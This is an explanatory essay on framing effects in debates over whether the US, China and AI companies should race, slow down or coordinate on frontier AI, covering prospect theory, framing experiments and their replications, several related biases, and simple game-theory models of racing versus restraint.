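# Framing biases in debates about AI coordination

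## What framing is and where it enters debates about AI coordination

Framing is the choice of words, numbers and comparisons used to describe something. A framing effect is a change in judgment or choice caused by how something is described when the relevant facts stay the same. Psychologists and political scientists have found framing effects in medical decisions, money gambles and opinion surveys. They also matter in the newer debate over whether the companies and governments developing advanced AI should race one another, slow down, pause or act jointly, because most people first hear the question from someone who already has a view on it.

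### One decision in three descriptions

Should the United States slow its frontier AI development, meaning work on the most capable systems, by one year?

President Donald Trump describes a slowdown as losing a lead. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said in September 2026, adding that the US was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. His wording adds three claims to the question of whether to slow down: AI development is a contest with a winner, the US is in front, and China would keep its speed while the US slowed down. The think tank LawAI reconstructs the reasoning in a commentary on the American reaction to r1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Advocates of a race took r1 as proof that China could at least match the best US models. They concluded that the US must race harder, because a country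 that does not race cannot win and losing would be disastrous.

Those claims can be checked. *America versus China*, an opinion piece in Mint, cites a Mozilla report that puts the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt, 4.4 months behind the top proprietary American ones. Many open-weight models are Chinese, so the figure is a rough stand-in for the national gap. If it is about right and China kept its speed, a one-year slowdown would use up the American lead more than twice over. But *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (Business Standard, 2026), written by an international relations scholar, argues that a US slowdown would slow China's advances too. In that case, the lead would shrink much less than the word "losing" suggests.

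Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes the same year as time bought for safety. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers use the time to advance alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend. This description assumes that a dangerous level of capability lies ahead, that researchers know how to use the extra time, and that they will use it. Amodei treats the second assumption as one that can become true over time. He thinks that proposals to slow down made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. By his own account, "buying time" had become a good description of a slowdown by 2026, though it was a poor one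 three years earlier.

A third group describes slowing down as joining a common effort. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development. That September, the Center for American Progress, a US think tank, argued that American and Chinese officials should use a planned dialogue to discuss steps both sides would take to moderate the speed of development. This framing adds a large assumption, that others will slow down as well and that each party will be able to tell whether they have. In the letter, which Mowshowitz reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories write that the world does not yet have the technical and governance tools to do this.

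The same people use more than one of these descriptions. Anthropic, in an essay on two scenarios for 2028, uses the language of the lead when it writes that America's present task is "largely to avoid squandering our advantage". Members of the public also want both to stay ahead and to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a survey of 2,051 US adults, most of whom thought that the US must develop AI faster than China, though the general preference was to slow down and very few wanted to stop completely. Someone with both opinions could answer the one-year question either way, depending on which opinion the wording brought to mind.

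### Equivalence frames, emphasis frames and invariance

Scholars have used the word "frame" for many things. Druckman (2001), in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, distinguishes frames in communication (the words and images a speaker uses) from frames in thought (a person's understanding of the situation). A framing effect occurs when the speaker's frame shapes the listener's. Druckman also divides framing effects by the kind of description that produces them.

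Equivalence frames are two or more descriptions that are logically the same, such as "90% survive" and "10% die", or 5% unemployment and 95% employment. These pairs contrast good news with bad, but *Equivalence and emphasis frames* (Brugman, 2025) also counts changes of scale, such as a rate per 100 people and the same rate per 10,000.

An emphasis frame is a description that stresses some true or arguable considerations over others. Druckman's example is a rally by a hate group, which one speaker presents as a matter of free speech and another as a matter of public safety. The two descriptions are not equivalent. All three descriptions of the one-year slowdown are emphasis frames, and they also include assumptions about what China will do and how developers will use the time.

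The principle of invariance applies to the first kind. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman state it as a condition on any theory of rational choice: different representations of the same choice problem should yield the same preference. They count two versions as the same problem if the decision maker, on reflection, would see them as alternative descriptions of it.

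Tversky and Kahneman illustrate a failure of invariance with an experiment by McNeil, Pauker, Sox and Tversky on treatments for lung cancer. Some respondents read the results as survival rates. Of 100 people who have surgery, 90 live through the operation and the period just after it, 68 are alive after one year and 34 after five. Of 100 who have radiation therapy, all live through the treatment, 77 are alive after one year and 22 after five. Other respondents read the same results as deaths, with 10 people dying during or just after surgery and none during radiation. Of the 217 people who read about survival, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% of the 336 who read about deaths. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that cutting the risk of immediate death from 10% to zero seems a bigger improvement than raising the survival rate from 90% to 100%. The effect was as large among experienced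 physicians as among clinic patients.

Differences between surgery and radiation can't justify that gap, because both groups had the same information about both treatments. Each respondent read only one version, so no one contradicted themselves. But if the two groups were alike to begin with, many people in each would have chosen differently had they read the other version. We would then have no more reason to treat one choice as what they really want than the other.

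Invariance does not have the same force against emphasis frames. As Druckman points out, someone who supports the rally after hearing about free speech and opposes it after hearing about public safety may have concluded that safety matters more, which is an ordinary reason to change one's mind. The same goes for someone who opposes the slowdown when it is described as a lost lead and supports it when it is described as a common effort. The second description implies that China slows down too, which is reasonable to take into account. Druckman still sees a danger in emphasis frames, since politicians may use them to steer people without their noticing. Showing such manipulation requires evidence about how listeners reach their opinions, not just a difference in the percentage who support a policy under each frame.

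Brugman and a colleague reviewed framing experiments in political communication and found that about nine in ten of the frames were emphasis frames. So in most of that literature, a change of answer doesn't prove that people were inconsistent.

The two kinds are also harder to tell apart than their definitions suggest. In surveys from the mid-1970s, 44 to 48% of Americans would "not allow" a Communist to give a speech, while only about 22% would "forbid" it. Most people would probably agree that these mean the same thing. Druckman contrasts this with a similar-looking finding, in which people favour more government assistance to "poor people" but oppose it for "people on welfare". Many poor people are not on welfare, so the two questions may concern different groups. Brugman notes that even when two wordings are logically equivalent, a speaker's choice between them can hint at what the speaker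 thinks.

Much of the vocabulary for slowing AI resembles the welfare case. Amodei says that pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress. A second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, and supports slowing it down. If a pollster found more support for "pacing" than for a "pause", the respondents might simply have noticed that these are different policies.

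### What there is to coordinate

AI coordination is agreement or mutual adjustment among AI developers or states about how fast, how safely or whether to build advanced AI. Two companies that each hold back a model because the other is doing so have coordinated, even without an agreement. The companies that matter most are the few at the frontier, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and the states that matter most are the US and China. Companies and states depend on each other to coordinate. Amodei notes that some agreements among companies would be legally difficult without government support, and a state that promised to slow down would have to make its companies comply.

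The main options differ in what each party would have to do. In a race, everyone builds as fast as possible. In a conditional slowdown, a party goes slower as long as some condition holds, usually that its rivals do the same or stay behind. Amodei's proposal is a conditional slowdown. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he holds that a slowdown must not let China overtake the US and its allies, and he wants restrictions on chip exports to prevent this. A pause stops some kind of development for a set period or until developers meet a condition. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, proposed something similar in an open letter calling for a conditional prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The letter had over 50,000 signatories, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter.

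Shared standards can hold every developer to the same tests or inspections without limiting the speed of development, for instance by placing outside evaluators inside each company. In a joint project, companies or states would build the most advanced systems together and would have to decide who controls the result.

### Where the wording comes in

Anyone who asks about these options has to make choices of wording, and at least five of them can move the answer.

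1. The probability asked for. A survey may ask how likely AI is to cause human extinction, or how likely humanity is to avoid extinction from AI. Those are equivalence frames and the two answers should add up to 100%. "How likely is AI to turn out well?" is a different question, because a future can be bad without extinction. The period matters too, and so does any condition, such as that nobody slows down.

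2. The date asked for. "In what year will AI be able to do this job?" and "How likely is it that AI can do this job by 2035?" both draw on the same beliefs about the future, so a consistent forecaster's answers should fit together.

3. The options offered. The polling centre AP-NORC asked whether AI was developing too fast, about right or too slow, and Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* gives the split as 64%, 27% and 8%. Someone can answer "too fast" without favouring any particular remedy. A question that offered only a race or a complete stop would leave no room for a conditional slowdown.

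4. The name given to the situation. The July letter from AI company employees, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, calls for neither a stop nor a pause. It became a request for a way to "slow AI down" in the headline of The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Trump, speaking at the United Nations, rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Some names also make claims about incentives. Readers of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) learn from the headline that the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by defecting whatever the other does; in a stag hunt, by contrast, each does best to cooperate if the other is likely enough to.

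5. The default assumed. "Should the US slow down?" takes the present speed as normal and asks for a reason to depart from it. "Should companies be free to continue at this speed?" asks for a reason to carry on. There is also a choice of which speed to compare with. Amodei believes that AI has advanced drastically faster since the summer of 2026, and says that progress would still seem fast under his plan, so a slowdown from today's rate need not be slow by the standards of earlier years.

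### What each kind of evidence can show

In choice experiments on framing, researchers give randomly chosen groups different descriptions of a problem whose numbers the researchers control. This is the cleanest way to show that the wording caused a difference in people's choices, but the problems usually concern diseases or gambles and have little in common with a decision about AI. In laboratory games, researchers vary the name of the game and participants play for real payoffs, so the researchers observe behaviour as well as opinion. However, the stakes are small, and the players do not answer to voters or shareholders.

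Surveys give more direct evidence about framing in AI debates. In a split-sample test, researchers give randomly chosen groups different wordings of a question and compare their answers, which shows how the wording affects stated opinion about AI at that moment. A poll with a single wording cannot show a framing effect. For example, the 64% of respondents who told AP-NORC that AI is developing too fast are evidence about opinion, but the result doesn't show how people would have answered a different question. Studies of officials have the advantage of testing people who might make decisions about AI coordination, though the decisions in these studies are usually hypothetical.

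Analysts of political language can count how often a frame appears in speech and writing. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, searched more than seven million articles from 2012 to 2020 for four ways of presenting AI. More than 95% of the articles used none of the four. Competition among great powers was the most common frame, and in 2020 it appeared about as often as the other three combined. CSET warns that convergence on this frame could undermine international work on standards and safety. That may be right, but counting articles cannot establish it. Journalists may write about competition because governments are competing, and readers may see the frame often without changing their opinions. To show that the frame affected policy, a researcher would need to connect the language to a decision and rule out the more obvious causes.

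In all of this evidence, a changed answer is a bias only if the wording gave no good reason to change it. This is quick to settle for true equivalence frames, unless the listener could infer something from the choice of words, but it takes more work for emphasis frames. A fair experiment on the one-year slowdown would vary only the description and state the same facts in every version, including whether China slows down too, how anyone would check, and what developers would do with the year.

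If support still moved, the wording might have drawn some respondents' attention to a real consideration they had overlooked, such as the value of a lead, and they would be right to take it into account. So the researcher would also have to set out the main considerations to every group before asking. If people given the same facts and arguments still answered differently about a "lost lead" and a "common effort", it would be hard to find a good reason for the difference. The same test applies whether the wording moves people towards restraint or towards speed.

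## Choice experiments and the biases behind framing effects

The best-known framing experiment is about a disease, and only the description of the options changes.

### The disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the US was preparing for an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people. The students chose between two programmes for fighting it, one with a certain result and one that was a gamble. One group read how many people would be saved under each programme, and the other read how many would die.

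| Group | Sure programme | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| "Saved" wording, 152 people | 200 people will be saved. **Chosen by 72%** | 1/3 probability that 600 people will be saved; 2/3 probability that no people will be saved. **Chosen by 28%** |
| "Die" wording, 155 people | 400 people will die. **Chosen by 22%** | 1/3 probability that nobody will die; 2/3 probability that 600 people will die. **Chosen by 78%** |

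If 600 people are at risk, saving 200 is the same as letting 400 die, and the gamble is the same in both rows. The two programmes have the same expected result, 200 survivors. Yet the share of students choosing the sure programme was 50 percentage points lower when the outcomes were described as deaths. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

### Prospect theory

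Their explanation is prospect theory, an account of how people actually choose under risk. In the older expected utility theory, a rational person multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and picks the option with the highest total. Relabelling an outcome doesn't change that total. In prospect theory, a person first settles on a reference point, judges each outcome as a gain or loss relative to it, and then values that gain or loss instead of the final state.

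A value function converts each gain or loss into a subjective value. It is concave for gains, so each further life saved adds a little less than the one before, and convex for losses, so each further death hurts a little less. It is also steeper for losses than for gains. Psychologists call this loss aversion: losing a sum of money hurts more than winning the same sum pleases. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, gives the formula that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992, with their median estimates:

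v(x) = x^0.88 for gains

v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses

Under the "saved" wording, the reference point is that all 600 people die, so the sure programme gains 200 lives, which is worth 200^0.88, or about 106. Saving all 600 is worth about 278, so a one-third chance of doing so is worth about 93, less than the sure programme. Under the "die" wording, the reference point is that nobody dies. A certain loss of 400 lives is worth about −439. A loss of 600 is worth about −627, so a two-thirds chance of it is worth about −418, which makes the gamble the less bad option.

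(The calculation leaves out the decision weights that replace probabilities in the full theory. People tend to give moderate and high probabilities too little weight, which in Tversky and Kahneman's account adds to the appeal of a sure gain and to the dislike of a sure loss.)

This reversal comes from the curvature of the value function, not from loss aversion. The factor of 2.25 multiplies both options under the "die" wording, so it can't change which is better. Loss aversion matters when a single option can bring either a gain or a loss. With the same formula, a coin toss to win or lose 100 dollars has a value of about −36, which is why people turn down fair bets. The 2.25 may be a little high, since the average is 1.955 in a meta-analysis of more than 600 estimates, which Kühberger cites.

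In an AI version of the disease problem, the US has a twelve-month lead over China. It can sign an agreement that leaves it four months ahead for certain, or refuse and face a one-third chance of keeping all twelve months and a two-thirds chance of keeping none. An adviser could say that the agreement keeps four months or that it gives up eight. If people value months of lead as they value lives and money, more of them will support the agreement under the first description and more will gamble under the second. This is an inference from prospect theory, not a finding about AI. If it holds, it matters for Trump's description of a slowdown as losing a lead, which takes the whole present lead as the reference point.

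People can also keep using an old reference point after their situation has changed. Tversky and Kahneman give the example of a bettor who has lost $140 at the races and is considering a $10 bet on a 15-to-1 long shot. If he measures from his current position, he could win $140 or lose $10. If he still measures from the start of the day, the bet is a chance to break even, and he will be more willing to take it. They point out that bets on long shots are most popular in the last race of the day. An AI company that measures itself against a lead it has already lost might cut corners on safety for the same reason, though this too is inference.

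### Certainty that depends on a condition

Tversky and Kahneman also varied how they described the conditions on which an outcome depended. In a two-stage game, players had a 75% chance of leaving with nothing and a 25% chance of reaching the second stage. Before the game began, they had to choose whether the second stage would give them $30 for certain or an 80% chance of $45. Of 85 people, 74% chose the $30.

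Another 81 people chose directly between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45. The overall odds were the same as in the two-stage version, but only 42% chose the $30. In the two-stage version, people seem to have treated the $30 as certain even though they had only a 25% chance of reaching the second stage. Tversky and Kahneman call this the pseudocertainty effect.

Arguments for a conditional slowdown often have two stages as well. A speaker who says "if China signs, inspections will guarantee that it complies" offers a guarantee that applies only if China signs, and listeners may give it more weight than the chance of a signature justifies. Describing a risk as eliminated could have a similar effect. In an unpublished study by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, people liked a vaccine that cut the chance of catching a disease from 20% to 10% better when it was described as giving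 full protection against one of two equally likely virus strains than when it was described as protecting in half of all cases. An AI agreement that "eliminates" one danger might win more support than one that halves the total danger, even if both reduce risk equally. Both applications to AI are inferences.

### How large and how reliable the effect is

Psychologists have repeated the disease problem many times, and the effect is real but usually smaller than in 1981. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Klein and colleagues (2014) tested it along with 12 other effects on 6,344 participants. Of the 36 samples, 25 came from the US and 11 from other countries. Every team followed the same procedure, and the estimate included every result, so selective publication could not inflate it. Kühberger reports an effect size of d = 0.60 from this project, where d is the difference between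 two groups in standard deviations.

Kühberger's first meta-analysis, in 1998, covered about 30,000 participants and gave a lower figure of 0.31. When he and Steiger repeated and extended it in 2018 with a correction for publication bias, they got 0.52. Such corrections normally lower an estimate, and Kühberger calls the rise somewhat surprising. Im and Chen surveyed more than 100,000 people in 49 countries during the Covid pandemic and found 0.61 on a closely related scale, on which the original result is about 1.05.

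A 1999 meta-analysis of more than 40 studies modelled on the disease problem found that 63% of choices went to the sure option when it was described as a gain and 41% when it was described as a loss, a difference of 22 percentage points. In 2022, DeKay and colleagues varied almost everything about the problem, including the subject (human lives, money, animals or crops), the amounts, the probabilities and whether the two options had equal expected values. The effect persisted across nearly all the variations and averaged about 26 points. The usual effect is therefore about half the original 50 points, but it extends well beyond diseases. This makes it more plausible that framing would also affect decisions about AI.

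Framing also affects careful and numerate people. Kühberger finds no consistent link between susceptibility to framing and thinking style, and only small effects of numeracy. Researchers have also run framing experiments on politicians. There is less evidence about choices with real stakes. When Kühberger and colleagues offered some participants real money and others hypothetical money, they found the classic pattern only for the larger payoffs.

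These results concern choices between a sure thing and a gamble. Two other kinds of framing are probably more common in arguments about AI. In attribute framing, people evaluate a single thing described in positive or negative terms, such as beef that is "85% lean" or "15% fat". In goal framing, a speaker urges an action by describing what people gain by taking it or lose by not taking it. Piñon and Gambara, in *A meta-analytic review of framming effect*, pooled 51 studies published between 1997 and 2003 and found effect sizes of 0.44 for risky choices, 0.26 for attributes and 0.44 for goals.

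Kühberger is much more sceptical about goal framing. He cites reviews in which its effect on persuasion was only about 0.10, and others in which it was mostly insignificant. "Slow down and we keep control of AI" and "fail to slow down and we lose control of AI" are goal frames. If these reviews are right, campaigners on either side shouldn't expect much from switching from one kind of frame to the other.

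### When a changed answer may be reasonable

The main objection to calling these effects irrational is that people learn something from a speaker's choice of words. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argue that responding differently to two logically equivalent descriptions is irrational only if the descriptions are also "information equivalent", meaning that a listener can infer nothing relevant to the choice from which one the speaker used.

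Sher and McKenzie's simplest case is a measuring cup filled to the halfway line. Speakers are more likely to call it "half empty" if it was full before, so the phrase is evidence that it was. In another experiment, they gave people background on either an impressive or an unimpressive research team and asked them to describe its record to a manager. People were more likely to report the number of successful projects when the team was impressive. A manager who hears "30 successes out of 50" rather than "20 failures out of 50" therefore has some reason to think well of the team. An earlier experiment had found that people do allocate more money to a team described by its successes.

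Listeners can draw the same inference when an AI company reports that its model refused 95% of dangerous requests. They may guess that 95% is high by industry standards, or that the company thinks so. The guess is reasonable if speakers generally choose their words this way, but a company with something to sell has an obvious motive to choose the flattering figure whatever the standard is.

In an experiment, the researcher assigns the wording at random, so it carries no real information. But participants still interpret it as they would in conversation, a habit that may serve them well elsewhere. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, compare this to visual illusions that come from a normally useful way of judging depth.

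Information leakage explains attribute framing well but, as McKenzie and colleagues accept, it explains the disease problem much less well. That problem describes both programmes in the same terms, so a speaker who says "saved" might be hinting at optimism about both. Someone would have to show why that hint favours the sure programme over the gamble, and McKenzie and colleagues know of no study that has.

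For risky choices they rely on a second argument. People's values may conflict or be too imprecise to rank two options, and then neither choice is wrong and the wording can determine which one they pick. If someone only cares about the expected number of survivors, the two disease programmes are exactly equal and any pattern of choices is permissible. Equal expected values can't be the whole explanation, since the effect also appeared when DeKay and colleagues made them unequal. Conflicting values are harder to rule out, and they seem likely in the AI case, where many people want both to stay ahead of China and to slow down. But if someone has no settled preference between a race and a slowdown, their answer under one wording is poor evidence of what they want, even if it isn't a mistake.

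Kahneman and Tversky wrote in 1984 that people who see their two conflicting answers still wish to be consistent. McKenzie and colleagues object that this claim rested on anecdote. In a 1993 study by Frisch, 69% of the people who had shown a framing effect on the disease problem in one experiment, and 47% in another, agreed that both versions called for the same answer. McKenzie and colleagues ran a similar experiment in which people read both versions. Under the "saved" wording, 71% chose the sure programme, compared with 55% under the "die" wording, and about a fifth of participants showed the effect individually. Those who did tended to rate answering the two versions differently as slightly reasonable, and reading arguments on both sides barely changed their views. However, these figures cover only the 53% of participants who passed a comprehension question, and people may defend an answer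 because they have just given it.

### Does "200 will be saved" mean "at least 200"?

Another objection is that the two disease problems describe different outcomes. David Mandel suggested in 2014 that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". On that reading, the sure programme might save more than 200 people in the first version and fewer than 200 in the second, so it would be sensible to find it more appealing in the first.

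Mandel asked participants how they had read the numbers. When the options had the usual incomplete wording, 64% chose "at least" and 30% chose "exactly". He found no framing effect among those who chose "exactly", but that group was small because the whole experiment had only 147 participants. People who read the numbers as exact may also differ from others in other ways.

In another experiment he added the word "exactly" to the options. With the original wording, 58% chose the sure programme in the "saved" version and 26% in the "die" version. With "exactly", the figures were 59% and 43%. The gap halved, but with about 38 people in each group the reduction was not statistically significant. Simmons and Nelson (2013), in *Exactly*, repeated the procedure with about 98 people per group and still found a strong framing effect. Their colleague Uri Simonsohn also uses the "exactly" wording in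 his classes. Among 250 students over two years, 63% chose the sure programme in the "saved" version and 25% in the "die" version. McKenzie and colleagues add that an "at least" reading is implausible for gambles with money, where the framing effect also occurs.

The more telling test is to describe the options in full. The usual wording of the sure programme states that 200 people are saved but omits the other 400. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, gave 1,697 US adults four problems each, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. With the usual wording, people took the gamble in 23.8% of choices about gains and 47.5% of choices about losses. With complete wording ("200 people are saved and 400 people are not saved" for gains, "200 people do not die and 400 people die" for losses), the figures were 25.0%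 and 34.9%.

Completing the descriptions therefore cut the gap from 23.7 points to 9.9, or by nearly 60%. The "at least" reading can explain at most that share of the gap in these data, because a full description both removes the ambiguity about the other 400 people and puts a bad fact next to the good one. The share is also imprecise, since only 118 people saw the standard wording. Several earlier studies had found that complete descriptions eliminate the effect, but most had fewer than 100 participants for that comparison and could easily have missed a gap of ten points.

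Whether a description is one-sided seems to matter a great deal. Among people who read only about lives or goods "saved", the share who took the gamble ranged from 11.3% to 62.0%, depending on which half of each option DeKay mentioned. Prospect theory can't explain this range because it has no rule for what people infer from an incomplete description.

DeKay compared several explanations, including the "at least" reading, and all predicted the choices reasonably well. Only one also removed the leftover effect, by treating "400 people will not be saved" as less bad than "no people will be saved". He fitted that adjustment to the data and had not preregistered it, although it also did well on data from an earlier experiment.

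In the invented case of the twelve-month lead, then, the adviser might remove much of the difference in effect between "keeps four months" and "gives up eight" by stating both figures.

### Anchoring and the answers on offer

Wording also affects the estimates that go into a decision. Anchoring happens when a number, scale or example that people saw earlier influences a later estimate. In 1995 Jacowitz and Kahneman asked people whether a quantity was more or less than a figure that was clearly too high or too low, then asked for their own estimate. People's estimates moved towards the figure. Klein and colleagues repeated a simpler version with four quantities: the distance from San Francisco to New York, the population of Chicago, the height of Mount Everest and the number of babies born each day in the US. Anchoring was one of the largest effects in their project and was larger than in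 the original study.

Anchoring could easily distort estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe if nobody slows down, since few people have a figure in mind before someone asks. Some direct evidence supports this. Survey respondents have given far lower figures for extinction risk when answering in odds, next to examples of rare events, than when answering in percentages. The six-month pause proposed in the well-known 2023 open letter may also anchor people's views of how long any pause should be, but this is an inference.

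The answer options can also act as a hint. In 1985 Schwarz and colleagues asked people how much television they watched each day. One scale's highest option was "more than two and a half hours", while the other had separate options only for amounts above that. Fewer people reported watching more than two and a half hours on the first scale, presumably because it made that amount look extreme. Klein and colleagues replicated this too. A poll on AI risk whose top category is "more than 5%" might likewise make 10% seem alarmist.

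Estimates also depend on how finely a question divides the possibilities. Tversky and Koehler set out the theory in 1994 under the name support theory. A person judging whether A or B is true weighs the support for each description, and the judged probability of A is

P(A) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind. Support attaches to descriptions and not to events. Unpacking a description into its parts tends to bring more evidence to mind, so the parts add up to more than the whole. In their experiment, one group put the share of American deaths from natural causes at 58%. Another group gave 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for other natural causes, which makes 73%.

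An opponent of an AI coordination agreement can use this effect by listing secret data centres, stolen models and evasive companies as separate ways for it to fail. A supporter can do the same with the dangers of a race. The listener's total estimate is then likely to be higher than the one they would have given for "failure" or "disaster" alone. This is an inference, and some of the increase may be justified, because a list can remind people of causes they had forgotten.

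In 2005 Fox and Clemen found a related bias, which they call partition dependence. People seem to start by spreading probability equally over whatever categories they see, then adjust too little. If a question asks whether the US or China will be first to build superintelligence, they start at one half each. If "another country" and "nobody this century" are also options, they start at one quarter each, and their estimate for China is likely to be lower. Fox and Clemen found that the bias shrinks as people know more about the subject, but that leading experts in decision analysis still show it. Applying this finding to AI forecasts is an inference from their experiments. The bias would be a serious problem for a survey that left out the possibility that nobody wins.

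### Status quo bias and omission bias

Status quo bias is the tendency to prefer an option just because it is the current state or default. In 1988 Samuelson and Zeckhauser asked people to imagine inheriting a large sum of money and choosing among several investments. Some were told they had inherited cash, and others that most of the money was already in one of the investments and could be moved at insignificant cost. People tended to choose an investment more often when the money was already in it. Samuelson and Zeckhauser found a similar pattern in real employees' choices of health plans and pensions, although the effort of switching may explain some of it.

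Loss aversion would help to explain this, since people count what they give up by leaving the status quo as a loss and what they get in return as a gain. In debates about AI, the bias could distort judgments about whether to change the present pace of development. It could favor either option, because continuing at today's speed is the default policy but will change the world faster than a slowdown would. Two people could both have the bias and still disagree if one is attached to current policy and the other to current life. The philosophers Bostrom and Ord devised a reversal test to detect the bias by asking whether a person who opposes a change in one direction would welcome a change in the other. Extending the finding from investments to the pace of AI is an inference.

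Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm from an action more severely than equal or greater harm from inaction. In a 1990 experiment, Ritov and Baron asked people to imagine a flu that would kill 10 in every 10,000 children and a vaccine that would prevent it but could itself kill. A parent who wanted only to minimize the child's risk of death would accept any vaccine that killed fewer than 10 in 10,000. Many people would accept the vaccine only if its risk was well below that, and some would accept no risk at all. Connolly and Reb later disputed how common the bias is in vaccination decisions, so its size is uncertain.

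The omission usually also preserves the status quo. Ritov and Baron separated the two in later experiments by using cases in which things would change unless someone acted. People still tended to react more strongly to bad results of action than to those of inaction.

In debates about AI coordination, the bias could distort comparisons between the deaths a slowdown might cause, for example by delaying new medicines, and the deaths unrestrained development might cause. For a government, imposing a slowdown is an act and letting companies carry on is an omission, but for a company, releasing a dangerous model is the act. A speaker can therefore shift blame in either direction by choosing whose decision to describe. This application to AI is also an inference. Calling the pattern a bias requires a moral assumption, since the law and many ethical theories treat killing as worse than letting die.

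### Zero-sum thinking and proposals from a rival

Zero-sum bias is the belief that one party's gain must be another's loss when it need not be. Meegan tested it in 2010 with students at a university that graded work against a fixed standard, so one student's high mark did not reduce anyone else's chance of getting one. He showed them the marks that most of a class had already received for a presentation and asked them to predict the next one. When many of the marks were high, students predicted more low ones, as if high marks were running out. A run of low marks did not lead them to predict more high ones, as it should have if they had simply expected good and bad luck to even out.

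The corresponding AI question is whether an agreement that benefits China must harm the US. An agreement that reduces the risk of losing control of AI could benefit both, and someone who assumes the total benefit is fixed would miss this. But some of what the two countries compete for is zero-sum, such as military superiority, so evidence of the bias would have to come from people who see a loss in agreement terms that plainly help both sides. Meegan's students predicted marks, so his result suggests that people could make this error about AI, but doesn't show that anyone does.

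Reactive devaluation is the tendency to think less of a proposal because a rival made it. In the 1980s, Lee Ross, Constance Stillinger and colleagues asked passers-by in the San Francisco Bay Area about a plan for deep cuts in American and Soviet nuclear weapons. When the interviewer attributed the plan to President Reagan, 90% thought it was even-handed or favoured the US. The figure was 80% when the interviewer attributed it to unnamed analysts, and 44% when the interviewer attributed it to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

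Klein and colleagues replicated a more general version, in which people agreed more with a quotation praising "a little rebellion" when they thought it came from George Washington than when they thought it came from Osama bin Laden. The effect varied between samples and tended to be stronger in the US.

Klein and colleagues also replicated an effect that favours cooperation. In 1950 Hyman and Sheatsley had asked Americans whether communist reporters should be free to work in the US. More people said yes if they had first answered whether communist countries should admit American reporters, apparently because they felt obliged to be consistent. Klein and colleagues found the same effect when they asked American participants about North Korea. A pollster might get more support for mutual inspection of data centres by asking whether China should admit American inspectors before asking whether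 the US should admit Chinese ones, rather than the other way round.

Americans may judge the same terms for an AI slowdown differently depending on whether Beijing, Washington or a rival company proposed them, but this is an inference from the arms-control study. Sher and McKenzie's point about information is especially relevant here, because the proposer's identity is evidence about the proposal. Gorbachev presumably would not have offered cuts that he thought would weaken the Soviet Union, so a passer-by who knew little about missiles had reason to be warier of them when he was named as the proposer. The proposer's identity is less useful to someone who can check the terms. An official who can count the warheads on each side has little reason to like the plan less when it comes from Moscow, but one who doesn't know how capable China's unreleased models are has more reason to wonder why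 China wants to slow down.

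## Game theory and laboratory games on naming a situation a contest

An official's suspicions about China matter because the best choice for one side can depend on what the other side does. Game theory, the mathematical study of such choices, gives the conditions under which restraint is the better choice. Those conditions also limit how much a word like "race" can change a decision.

### Two games with one different number

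Suppose two AI developers, A and B, each decide whether to restrain development or race, without knowing the other's decision. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains, A gets 4 for restraining and 3 for racing. If B races, A gets 0 for restraining and 2 for racing. Each developer does best by matching the other, so this is a stag hunt. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither developer can do better by changing only its own choice, but both developers prefer mutual restraint.

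A has to act on a guess about B. If p is the probability that B restrains, A's expected payoffs are

restrain: 4p + 0(1 − p) = 4p

race: 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p

If p is A's confidence that B will restrain, restraint is the better choice for A when 4p > 2 + p, which means p > 2/3. At 70% confidence, restraint is worth 2.8 and racing 2.7, while at 60% restraint is worth 2.4 and racing 2.6.

Now suppose the payoff to racing alone rises from 3 to 5, perhaps because the first to build the technology would gain a lasting military advantage.

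| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Racing is now worth 5p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 3p. Restraint would be better only if 4p > 2 + 3p, which requires p > 2, and no probability is greater than 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Even if A were certain that B would restrain, A would get 5 by racing and only 4 by restraining. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each by restraining.

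Calling either situation a race does not change the payoffs in the tables. But in the stag hunt, the word could change the outcome by lowering A's confidence in B from 70% to 60%. In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer that cares only about its own payoff does worse by showing restraint, however confident it is in the other developer.

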